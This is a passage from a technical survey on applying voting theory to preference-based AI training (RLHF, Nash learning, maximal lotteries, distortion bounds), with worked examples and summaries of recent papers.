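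The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground, already uses the Schulze method to select AI-written statements. It drafts several candidates, predicts how each participant would rank them, and applies the method to the predicted rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report that participants (5,734 in total) preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. That comparison tests the whole system against human mediators, so it doesn't show that the Schulze method chose better statements than a Borda count would have. The Condorcet guarantee also applies only to the predicted rankings. If the predictions are wrong, the chosen statement can lose a majority vote to another candidate among the actual participants.

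### Training on the majority's verdict

A developer can get Copeland's rule out of ordinary reward-model training by changing only the labels. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose replacing all the raters' labels on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The loss becomes

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\left[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac12\right] \log \sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right)$$

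where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The argument that led from the Bradley–Terry loss to the Borda score still applies, but with each share of raters rounded to 0 or 1. At a finite minimum,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right) = w(y)$$

where $w(y)$ is the number of majority contests $y$ wins. A response therefore gets a higher reward than another exactly when it wins more contests. As Halpern and colleagues point out, many prominent developers already take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, usually because they regard the minority's labels as noise.

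This argument has a gap in the case that matters most, when a Condorcet winner exists. The proof by Xiao and colleagues sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which no finite rewards can do here. A Condorcet winner wins all $m-1$ of its contests, so the left side would have to equal $m-1$, but each $\sigma$ is below 1 for any finite rewards. The loss therefore has no finite optimum, and the Condorcet winner's reward grows without limit, as a unanimous favourite's does in ordinary training.

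Ford found in 1957 that a unique finite fit exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains. No such fit exists if one response never loses, because no chain can lead to it. When several raters label each pair, both responses usually win some of the time. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that this is enough for a fit to exist, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses. Majority labels leave only one winner per pair, so a finite fit exists only if majority cycles connect all the responses.

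The claim about the order of the rewards is easy to rescue. If the developer adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, the minimum is finite and satisfies

$$f(r(y)) + \lambda r(y) = w(y) + \tfrac12$$

with the same increasing function $f$ as in the Borda proof. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so the rewards follow the number of wins exactly. Stopping early also works if training starts from equal rewards and adjusts them in small steps, because whenever two rewards are equal, the one with more wins rises faster.

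Majority labels treat a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split the same, so the size of the reward gap depends on the penalty $\lambda$ rather than on the size of the majority. In the 100-rater example, the majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C. A's reward is about 1.8 above B's with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 3.4 above with $\lambda = 0.01$. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the language model ends up producing A about 6 times as often as B with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 30 times as often with $\lambda = 0.01$. Ordinary training on A and B alone gives a difference of 0.2, which makes A only 1.2 times as likely as B.

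The method also needs more raters, which Xiao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Because only a narrow majority of raters prefers A to B, the majority label from three random raters favours A only 57% of the time. With 25 raters this rises to about 69%, and reaching 95% takes about 270. By contrast, the average of 25 raters' scores puts B above A more than 99.9% of the time, because B's lead in average ratings is large.

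These results assume that the model can give each response any reward. Ge and colleagues found that majority labels can violate unanimity when the reward is linear.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF, with no change to the labels, already usually finds the Condorcet winner, which seems to contradict the Borda result. Developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair, so most pairs have a single label. That label is automatically the majority label, and standard training is then the same as training on majority verdicts. Xiao and colleagues offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many requirements from voting theory.

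The theorem assumes that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, although different people may label different pairs. Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of recorded comparisons between $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins. With one label per pair, this share is 0 or 1, so a "Condorcet winner" is a response that won every comparison it appeared in. The guarantee therefore covers only the observed labels, which can easily differ from the preferences of the wider population they are supposed to represent.

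In the 100-rater example, suppose a different random rater labels each of the three pairs. B beats C for certain. A beats B with probability 0.55 and A beats C with probability 0.55. The possible results are:

| Winner of every recorded comparison | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 30% |
| B | 45% |
| None (the labels form a cycle) | 25% |

A wins every majority contest in the population, but it comes first in the labels less than a third of the time, and B comes first more often than A does. When the labels form a cycle, training gives all three responses the same reward, so B can tie with C even though every rater prefers B to C.

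If one rater labels all three pairs and answers consistently, there are no cycles, but the Condorcet winner is just that rater's favourite. Xiao and colleagues assume that one person's comparisons may form cycles, but they cite OpenAI's practice of having a labeller rank four to nine responses, which seems closer to the consistent case.

A reward model also has to generalise across prompts, and when it does, it again tends to rank responses by Borda count. Suppose thousands of prompts ask nearly the same question, each with versions of A, B and C and one random label per pair. A model that memorised each prompt separately would reproduce each prompt's accidental winner. A model that recognised the prompts as similar would give A the same reward throughout, and likewise B and C. Across the thousands of labels, A beats B 55% of the time, so the total loss is close to the loss for the whole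 population, and the best fit puts B first. The one-label theorem therefore applies less as a reward model gets better at learning from similar prompts.

The theorem holds in its own setting, apart from the same problem with infinite rewards, but it is a poor explanation of RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", because it results from developers' reluctance to pay for more labels. Dong and colleagues cite the result with its one-rater assumption, but readers could easily mistake their wording for a claim about people, when it is only about labels.

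### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A language model doesn't have to settle on one answer, since it samples its responses. A *maximal lottery* uses this freedom to avoid breaking cycles arbitrarily. Let

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$$

be the majority margin as a share of all raters. In the game, two players each choose a probability distribution over responses. One response is then drawn from each distribution, and the first player receives $M(y,z)$ from the second. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if its expected payoff is at least zero whatever the other player does:

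$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } q$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such distribution exists. Germain Kreweras proposed it as a voting rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in the 1980s.

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the 100-rater example, $M(A,B)$ and $M(A,C)$ are both 0.1, so always choosing A earns 0.1 times the probability that the opponent puts on B and C. The opponent does best by also choosing A, so the maximal lottery is A with certainty, whether or not C is included. The 45 raters who put A last get nothing from the randomness, whereas a rule that gives groups shares in proportion to their size would give them some of the probability.

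For the 15 raters and the responses D, E, F and G, the maximal lottery gives D a weight of 7/15, E 5/15 and G 3/15. D beats G, G beats E and E beats D, and each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Each one's average gain against one opponent therefore equals its average loss to the other. D, for example, gains 5 × 3/15 against G and loses 3 × 5/15 to E. F would lose to this mixture by an average of 3 raters, so it gets no weight. For the 100 raters, the same calculation gives about 38% to E, 35% to G and 27% to D. F again gets no weight, although minimax and the Schulze method both choose it.

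Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, brings this game into training. The developer fits a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the chance that a rater prefers the first. The language model then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Since $M = 2P - 1$ when there are no ties, this is the same game on a different scale. In practice, the language model plays against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is the maximal lottery, as long as raters indifferent between two responses pick one at random. Xiao and colleagues also credit *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long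 and colleagues, 2025) with showing that Nash learning can be Condorcet-consistent.

A preference model can represent a cycle, which a single reward per response cannot. It also makes better use of single labels. Given the thousands of similar prompts imagined above, a reward model would learn to rank B first. A preference model would learn from the same data that 55% of raters prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C, so Nash learning would choose A.

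Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used one prompt asking for a favourite colour, with red, green and blue as the possible answers. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they randomly drew two colours and one member of an artificial population, and recorded which colour that member preferred. They then trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a Nash learning method.

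The first population had the preferences of their five-person colour example, in which a majority puts blue first but red has the highest Borda score. RLHF produced red and self-play produced blue, each with probability close to 1. When the experimenters removed green, RLHF switched to blue and self-play continued to produce blue. In a third population, the preferences of equal-sized groups combined to form a cycle. Self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF settled on a single colour, in this case green.

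These results match the theory closely, but the test was easy. A model choosing among three words can try every answer many times, and the population's preferences contained no errors. The experiments show that training can reach the maximal lottery when there are only a few possible responses, but not how close it gets when the responses are paragraphs and the preference model must predict how raters would judge most pairs.

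Developers also keep the trained model close to its starting point, as in RLHF, and this changes the answer. Halpern and colleagues give the penalised game, in which each player pays $\tau$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. At its solution,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\left(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\right)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from the trained model. This is a Borda score whose opponents come from the model itself. If the model produces C with probability $c$, then A's score minus B's is $0.05 - 0.5c$, the same formula as for Bradley–Terry training on samples containing a fraction $c$ of C. The difference is that C now disappears from the list of opponents as training makes it less likely.

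Suppose the three responses in the 100-rater example start out equally likely:

| Penalty $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

With a strong penalty, C is still chosen often enough for B to rank above A. A ranks first only when $\tau$ is below about 0.18. Nash learning is Condorcet-consistent in theory because the theory omits the penalty, so a developer who sets a strong penalty out of caution could still get a Condorcet violation.

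Near-duplicates also remain a problem. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the combined weight of that response and its copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect the lottery no matter how similar they are to the original.

### When taking part makes things worse

Condorcet-consistent rules that choose a single winner can produce the *no-show paradox*, in which a rater gets a better result by abstaining than by giving an honest ranking. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every such rule has this defect when there are at least four responses and enough raters.

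For example, Kemeny's rule picks G for the 15 raters above. Now suppose four more raters join, all ranking G first, D second, E third and F last. D had lost to E and F by 3 each, but now beats both by 1. Its margin over G falls from 5 to 1. D is now the Condorcet winner, so Kemeny's rule must pick it. Adding four raters who ranked G first has made G lose.

The example extends to a proof that switching to another Condorcet-consistent rule doesn't help. Suppose such a rule never gives anyone a reason to stay away. It can't pick G from the 15 raters, for the reason just given. It can't pick E either, because adding six raters who put E first and G second would make G the Condorcet winner, and those six would lose their favourite by taking part. The same argument, with six added raters who put F first and G second, rules out F. So the rule has to pick D.

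Now four different raters join the original 15, ranking F first, then D, E and G. If they had stayed away, D would have won, so the rule must now pick either D or F. With all 19 raters counted, the relevant margins are:

| Contest | Margin, 19 raters |
|---|---|
| F beats D | 7 |
| E beats F | 5 |
| G beats E | 3 |
| G beats F | 3 |
| D beats E | 1 |

If the rule picks F, adding four raters who rank F first and E second makes E the Condorcet winner. If it picks D, adding six raters who rank D first and F second makes F the Condorcet winner. Either way, the added raters make their favourite lose by taking part, so no such rule exists.

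With three responses, minimax with a suitable tie-breaking rule avoids the no-show paradox. Rules that add up points, such as the Borda count and the mean-rating rule, avoid it with any number of responses, because a new rater who gives response A more points than response B can't help B overtake A.

The no-show paradox gives paid annotators little incentive to abstain, because they would lose their pay and rarely know enough to exploit it. It matters more in open consultations, where people choose whether to take part, though even there they would need to know a great deal about everyone else's rankings to exploit it.

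A related problem arises when a developer recruits more raters from an underrepresented group to give its views more weight. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, this correction can replace the group's favourite with something the group likes less. The developer should still correct an unrepresentative sample, since the earlier result came from the wrong mix of people, but shouldn't assume that adding raters from a group always improves the result for that group.

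### When two groups agree and their union doesn't

Condorcet-consistent rules can also pick the same response for two groups and a different one when the groups are combined. Suppose six raters judge responses U, V and W. Two rank them U, V, W, two rank them V, W, U, and two rank them W, U, V. The majorities form a symmetrical cycle, so the rule has to break a tie. Say it picks U.

In a second group, two raters rank the responses U, W, V and one ranks them W, U, V. U beats W by 2 to 1 and V by 3 to 0, so the rule must pick U again. But among all nine raters, W beats both U and V by 5 to 4, so W is the Condorcet winner even though the rule picked U for both groups. If the rule breaks the first group's tie in favour of V or W instead, relabelling the responses in the second group gives the same contradiction.

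Peyton Young showed in the 1970s that rules that always choose the Condorcet winner cannot avoid this problem. Among rules that use only rankings and treat all raters and all responses alike, essentially the only ones that avoid it are those that award points for each place on a ballot, as Borda's does. The mean-rating rule also avoids it, because a response with the highest average in both groups has the highest average overall. Kemeny's rule partly avoids it. If two groups produce the same full ranking, so does their union, because the numbers of agreeing judgments add up. But the rule's first choice can still change when the groups agree on the winner and not on the rest of the ranking.

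Under these rules, a response that wins in every batch of ratings might not win when the batches are combined. This defect is more relevant to sampled raters than the no-show paradox, because it can occur without anyone acting strategically. Developers combine data from different countries, contractors and months, and agreement between those batches is weaker evidence about the combined result than it seems.

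This problem can occur only when at least one group has no Condorcet winner. If U beats every other response by majority in both groups, it also does so in their union, because the sum of two positive margins is positive. If the groups are large random samples from the same population, their margins will also be similar, and merging them will rarely change anything except a close result.

### How a lottery escapes both problems

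Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries satisfy versions of both requirements. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the margins in two groups, counted in raters, then the union's margins are $M_1 + M_2$. A lottery with an expected payoff of at least zero against every opponent under both $M_1$ and $M_2$ also has one under their sum, so a lottery that is maximal for both groups is maximal for their union. In the nine-rater example, the first group's lottery gives each response probability 1/3 and the second group's gives U probability 1, so the groups appeared to agree only because a tie was broken.

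A rater never loses by taking part, in the following sense. Let $p$ be the lottery without the rater and $p'$ the lottery with the rater. By definition, $p$ does at least as well as $p'$ among the other raters, and $p'$ does at least as well as $p$ once the rater is counted. The rater must therefore be at least as likely to prefer a response drawn from $p'$ to one drawn from $p$ as the reverse.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a rater might care much more about avoiding a terrible response than about how often one draw beats another, and the lottery doesn't account for that. Giving different users different answers at random is harmless for questions of taste, and may even be welcome, but people in the same position could reasonably object to getting different advice by chance about medical risk or legal rights.

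### Blindness to strength of preference

All the rules in this section, including maximal lotteries, use only the number of raters who prefer one response to another. In the 100-rater example, they would still choose A if the larger group rated A 6.01 and B 6, or if it rated A 10 and B 0. They would also choose A whether the smaller group found it slightly worse than B or intolerable. With the actual ratings, B's average is 3.05 points higher than A's, and that difference is the utilitarian loss from choosing A. Theorists have worked out worst-case bounds for this kind of loss.

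This drawback occurs even with two responses and a clear majority. It doesn't depend on how raters behave or why they take part, as the no-show paradox does, and it doesn't require a cycle, as the problem of merging groups does. A developer who believes that ratings from different people aren't comparable loses little by ignoring the size of rating gaps, but one who believes that the smaller group's eight-point gap reflects a serious harm has a reason to reject every Condorcet-consistent rule.

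## Welfare lost when strength of preference is not recorded

The *utilitarian welfare* of a response is its average value to the raters. If rater $i$ values response $y$ at $u_i(y)$, then

$$W(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(y)$$

If the ratings in the 100-rater example measure value correctly, B's welfare is 7.35 and A's is 4.30, so a rule that picks A achieves 59% of the available welfare. A developer who has only comparisons can't calculate either number.

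### Equal win rates, different welfare

Suppose a second population of 100 raters also splits 55–45 between A and B, but here the larger group has the strong preference:

| Population | 55 raters' values | 45 raters' values | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A 7, B 6 | A 1, B 9 | 4.30 | 7.35 |
| Second | A 9, B 1 | A 6, B 7 | 7.65 | 3.70 |

If raters always choose the response they value more, A wins 55% of comparisons in both populations. A rule that uses only comparisons must therefore treat the populations alike. Unless it chooses at random, it picks the same response for both, and that response is the worse choice for one of the populations.

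Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about strength of preference. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values, choosing $y$ over $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big)$$

The parameter $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow values. At $\eta = 0$ everyone chooses at random, and when $\eta$ is large, everyone almost always chooses the response they value more.

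If the ratings in the 100-rater example are divided by 10, A wins more than half of its comparisons with B only when $\eta$ is above about 23. At $\eta \approx 23$, the 55 raters who prefer A choose it about 91% of the time, although they value it only 0.1 more than B. If they choose A less often than that, B wins most comparisons, because the other 45 raters choose B almost every time.

Noise therefore makes the win rates reflect strength of preference, but only partly. As Halpern and colleagues point out, two populations can have the same win rates and different welfare unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its lead in value. For example, let $\eta = 5$, and suppose 5% of raters value B at 1 and A at 0, while 95% value A at 0.021 and B at 0. Each response wins half the comparisons, as it would if every rater valued A and B equally. But B's welfare is 0.05 and A's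 is about 0.02. The small group's preference is 48 times as strong as the large group's, but it moves a rater's chance of choosing their preferred response only 19 times as far from 50%, because no chance can exceed 100%.

### Distortion

*Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the outcome a rule picks. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible welfare, and one with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of it.

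Suppose 55 raters value response A at 0.01 and B at 0, while another 45 value A at 0 and B at 1. If each rater chooses the response they value more, majority rule picks A, even though A's average welfare is 0.0055 and B's is 0.45. The ratio between the two, called the distortion, is about 82, and it grows without limit as the larger group's preference gets weaker. Tossing a coin between the responses has a worst-case distortion of only 2, because its expected welfare is always at least half that of the better response. A rule that ignores the raters can therefore do better than majority rule on a worst-case measure.

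Theorists often avoid this result by assuming that each rater's values add up to 1. If a fraction $f$ of raters prefer A, the worst case for A is that those raters value both responses at 0.5, while the rest value B at 1 and A at 0. B's total value is then $2/f - 1$ times A's, which is 2.6 times for a 55–45 split and never more than 3 times when a majority prefers A.

With more responses, even this assumption isn't enough. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favourite, and all rank a fourth response second. The fourth response beats every favourite by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda score. But if everyone's second choice is worth almost nothing to them, the fourth response has a welfare close to zero, while each favourite has a welfare of about one third. The Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule therefore have infinite distortion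 in this setting. Plurality, which counts only first choices, has the best worst-case guarantee among rules that pick a single response without randomness, although few voting theorists recommend it.

### Bounds for reward models and Nash learning

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) obtained much better bounds in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by assuming that raters' choices are noisy. In their model, values lie between 0 and 1, each rater follows the individual Bradley–Terry model above, and the number of raters grows without limit. They call $\eta$ the temperature, although a higher $\eta$ means less noise.

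With these choices, the previous example no longer has an infinite ratio. Raters who barely prefer the fourth response to someone else's favourite choose it only about half the time, so each favourite beats the fourth response.

The main step in their proofs is an inequality. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins against $z$, then

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(y) - \left(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\right) W(z)$$

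The first coefficient is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and the second is its total rise over the whole range of values. If $y$ wins at least half its comparisons with $z$, the left side is at least zero, and so

$$W(z) \le D\,W(y), \qquad D = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - 1/2} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

No rule can guarantee a distortion below $D$ if each rater makes one comparison and there are many responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues extend the 5% example. A small minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at the same small amount. With the right group sizes, every response wins half its comparisons against every other, but the special response has $D$ times the welfare. The data look the same whichever response is special,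 so no rule can pick it out more reliably than chance.

Nash learning achieves this bound. The policy it finds wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest welfare, so by the inequality its distortion is at most $D$.

Standard Bradley–Terry training has a weaker guarantee. The response with the highest Borda score only has to do well on average against its opponents, so the proof uses the inequality twice and gives an upper bound of $D^2$. For large $\eta$, the worst case is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the best possible.

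| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response valued 0.1 higher | Nash learning ($D$) | Ceiling for Bradley–Terry training ($D^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 10 | 100 |

The study of repeated comparisons described earlier gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. If a rater picks their preferred response 80% of the time, then $\eta$ times the difference in value is about 1.4. If a typical difference is a quarter of the range, $\eta$ is about 5.5 and $D$ is about 2.8. A smaller typical difference would mean a larger $\eta$.

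The bounds also assume that $\eta$ is the same for everyone, so a person who chooses consistently between trivial alternatives is counted as caring a great deal about them. The doubts about comparing ratings across people therefore apply here too, with consistency of choice as the common unit instead of points on a scale.

### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Bradley–Terry training can do far worse when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. For example, with $\eta = 10$ and three responses, H, J and K, almost all raters might value K at 1, H at 0.1 and J at 0, while three in 10,000 value J at 1 and both H and K at 0. H then has about 330 times the welfare of J. If the developer draws K about 22,000 times as often as H or J when forming pairs, nearly every comparison involving H or J is against K, and both almost always lose. J gets the higher reward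 because the few raters who value it at 1 make it win slightly more often than H.

This wouldn't matter if the language model could move to K, which has the highest reward and the highest welfare. But if it starts out almost never producing K, the limit on how far it can move from its starting point leaves only H and J within reach, and it moves to J. Gölz and colleagues show that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the loss can be unlimited even for a fixed $\eta$. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $D$ in all these cases, measured against the best policy within the same distance of the starting point.

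The example depends on most comparisons including a response that the language model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad Bradley–Terry training can be when the compared responses come from the starting model.

### What the bounds imply for the choice of rule

The inequality also gives a guarantee for every Condorcet-consistent rule. A Condorcet winner in these noisy comparisons either has the highest welfare or beats the response that does, so its welfare is at least $1/D$ of the maximum. When there is a cycle and no contests are tied, the winner under Copeland's rule has at least $1/D^2$ of the maximum welfare. This is because the winner either has the highest welfare, beats the response that does, or beats another response that beats it, so the inequality applies at most twice.

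A developer who has only comparisons can't defend standard reward models on the ground that scores protect welfare better than majority contests do, because majority contests have the better worst-case guarantees. The welfare argument for a score-based rule needs ratings that are honest and comparable between people. With such ratings, the mean-rating rule has a distortion of 1.

Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than Bradley–Terry training, but it can still produce less welfare in a particular case. If the raters in the 100-rater example always choose the response they value more, Nash learning picks A and Bradley–Terry training picks B, which has higher welfare. At $\eta = 10$, both methods pick B.

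### Bounds for linear utilities

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) again assumed that raters rank responses without error. They also assumed that the value a rater places on a response is a weighted sum of the response's $d$ features, as in the linear rewards described earlier. Each response's features are non-negative and add up to 1, and so do each rater's weights. Every rater's weights must also be a mixture of the responses' feature lists, which rules out raters who value none of the responses.

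One of their rules shortlists the response with the most of each feature, then picks the shortlisted response that the most raters prefer to the others. Every rater gives some feature a weight of at least $1/d$, and the shortlisted response for that feature has at least $1/d$ of it, so every rater values their favourite on the shortlist at $1/d^2$ or more. The shortlist has at most $d$ responses, so the winner is the favourite of at least $1/d$ of the raters. Its welfare is therefore at least $1/d^3$, and since no response has a welfare above 1, the distortion is at most $d^3$.

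No deterministic rule can guarantee better than the order of $d^2$. A lottery can lower this to the order of $\sqrt{d}$ if the developer knows the features, and a different lottery guarantees the order of $d$ if the developer doesn't. None of these bounds depends on the number of responses, so adding duplicates doesn't weaken them. But reward models have many features. The experiment on the Habermas Machine data used 768, which makes $\sqrt{d}$ about 28 and $d^2$ about 590,000, so the guarantees give little information about real systems.

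Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik tested two datasets and found that in both, the worst possible distortion fell as the number of features rose, although the theoretical bounds rise. For each number of features, they drew 20 samples of film ratings, each with 100 users and 25 films, and calculated the worst distortion consistent with the users' rankings. They did the same for a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion.

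### Aims that one comparison per rater cannot serve

Some aims depend on how evenly welfare is spread as well as on its average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that everyone values at 2 and another that half the raters value at 3 and half at 1. Both average 2, but the first scores higher on *Nash welfare*, the product of the raters' values, and on other measures that favour the worst-off. If each rater compares the two responses once, the result is 50–50, as it would be if everyone were indifferent.

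*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that this limit remains even when linear utilities make average welfare easier to find. In its model, one comparison per rater is enough to pick the response with the highest average welfare. This is consistent with the two-response example because linear utilities connect different pairs. A rater with a weak preference on one pair would choose differently on a slightly altered pair, so answers spread over many pairs give information about strength that answers on one pair don't. But one comparison per rater still can't show how widely values vary between raters, so it isn't enough to pursue any goal that takes inequality into account or to choose a set of responses that represents the population.

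Developers can recover the whole distribution of raters' weights if each rater makes two comparisons, or makes one and also marks how much better the preferred response is. Those who collect graded verdicts, as NVIDIA did, but keep only the winner therefore discard the information these other aims require. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result when raters choose the best of three responses. Both results depend on assumptions about how values are structured.

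### Asking the same person again

Without linear utilities, a developer can learn how strongly people feel by repeating a comparison. Indifferent raters give the same answer twice half the time, while raters with strong preferences almost always do. In the example where 5% of raters strongly prefer B, a rater's two answers match 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. From this the developer can tell that some raters have preferences, but not which side feels more strongly, because the figure would be the same if the 5% preferred A.

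A third answer settles it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, propose a score for a rater who chooses a response $w$ times out of $k$:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(H_w - H_{k-w}\right), \qquad H_j = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1j, \quad H_0 = 0$$

With three answers, choosing a response all three times counts for 1.83 (before dividing by $\eta$), and choosing it twice counts for 0.5. A majority vote would count both as one win. In the 5% example, the average score is zero after one or two repetitions and favours B after three.

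If the two closest options differ in welfare by $\Delta$, the number of repetitions this method needs grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in general. A simpler method estimates each rater's difference in value and cuts off estimates outside the possible range. It needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions because the cut-off makes strong preferences look weaker than they are. A third method varies the number of repetitions at random and needs only a constant number on average, although its maximum still grows with $\log(1/\Delta)$.

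Existing datasets rarely contain enough repeated answers by the same person to the same question. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and those votes covered different questions. Repeated answers also help only if they are independent, because someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it looks more certain than they are.

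### Response times and combined ratings

A developer who can't identify raters or return to them could record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for one option builds up to a threshold at a speed proportional to the difference in value, so people with stronger preferences tend to choose faster. In the 5% example, the raters who strongly prefer B would take about 40% as long on average as the others. If we ignore the times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry.

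Their estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, and averages the weighted choices. It approaches the true average difference in value as the number of raters grows, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. They tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between payments at different times. It did as well as a version that was given the threshold in advance, while the error of a method based on choices alone stopped shrinking as data accumulated.

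The main weakness is the assumption that everyone has the same threshold, which corresponds to a shared $\eta$, so a cautious rater would look indifferent. Language model responses also take time to read, and differences in reading speed could easily obscure differences in preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so the method remains untested on the data it is meant for.

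Ratings can also supplement comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between a response and an imaginary neutral one, whose position the model learns from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget, collecting both kinds of judgment gave more accurate scores than either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on them. But the model gives each item a single underlying score and treats disagreement as noise, so it makes better use of a budget when raters share a scale of quality but doesn't account for raters who value the same response differently.

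### Distortion measured on real ratings

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison, trained policies on the comparisons from nine tenths of the people, and measured welfare with the ratings from the rest. In the main test, the simulated choices always matched the higher rating, so $\eta$ was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee.

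For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts or people with children, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Serving the four coffees with equal probability gave 1.12, so a policy trained for the whole population left at least one group worse off than no training. A policy that could use people's group memberships reached 1.08. At $\eta = 4$, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.27 and the group-based policy had 1.09.

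These losses are small compared with the theoretical worst cases because Brodkey and colleagues required both the policies and the benchmark to stay fairly close to an equal mix of the four coffees, which limits how much welfare any policy can lose. They also chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and they describe the study as exploratory.

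## How often score-based and majority rules disagree

Invented examples can show how bad a Condorcet violation could be, but not how often violations happen. Their frequency depends on how often a Condorcet winner exists and how often the rule picks it when it does. If 90% of profiles have a Condorcet winner and the rule picks it in 90% of those, 9% of all profiles contain a violation. The size of the overruled majority also matters, since overruling 51% of raters is much easier to defend than overruling 89%.

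### Condorcet winners in elections and polls

Public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, but small online polls often don't. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots while testing a voting rule based on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages:

| Collection | Number | Average options | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
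|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| US elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

(The averages for online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

The polls come from a free website, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service. A Condorcet winner has to beat more rivals when the list is longer. In a small group, chance has more influence and ties are common. An option that ties with a rival isn't a Condorcet winner, so some of the other 26% of polls may contain ties rather than cycles.

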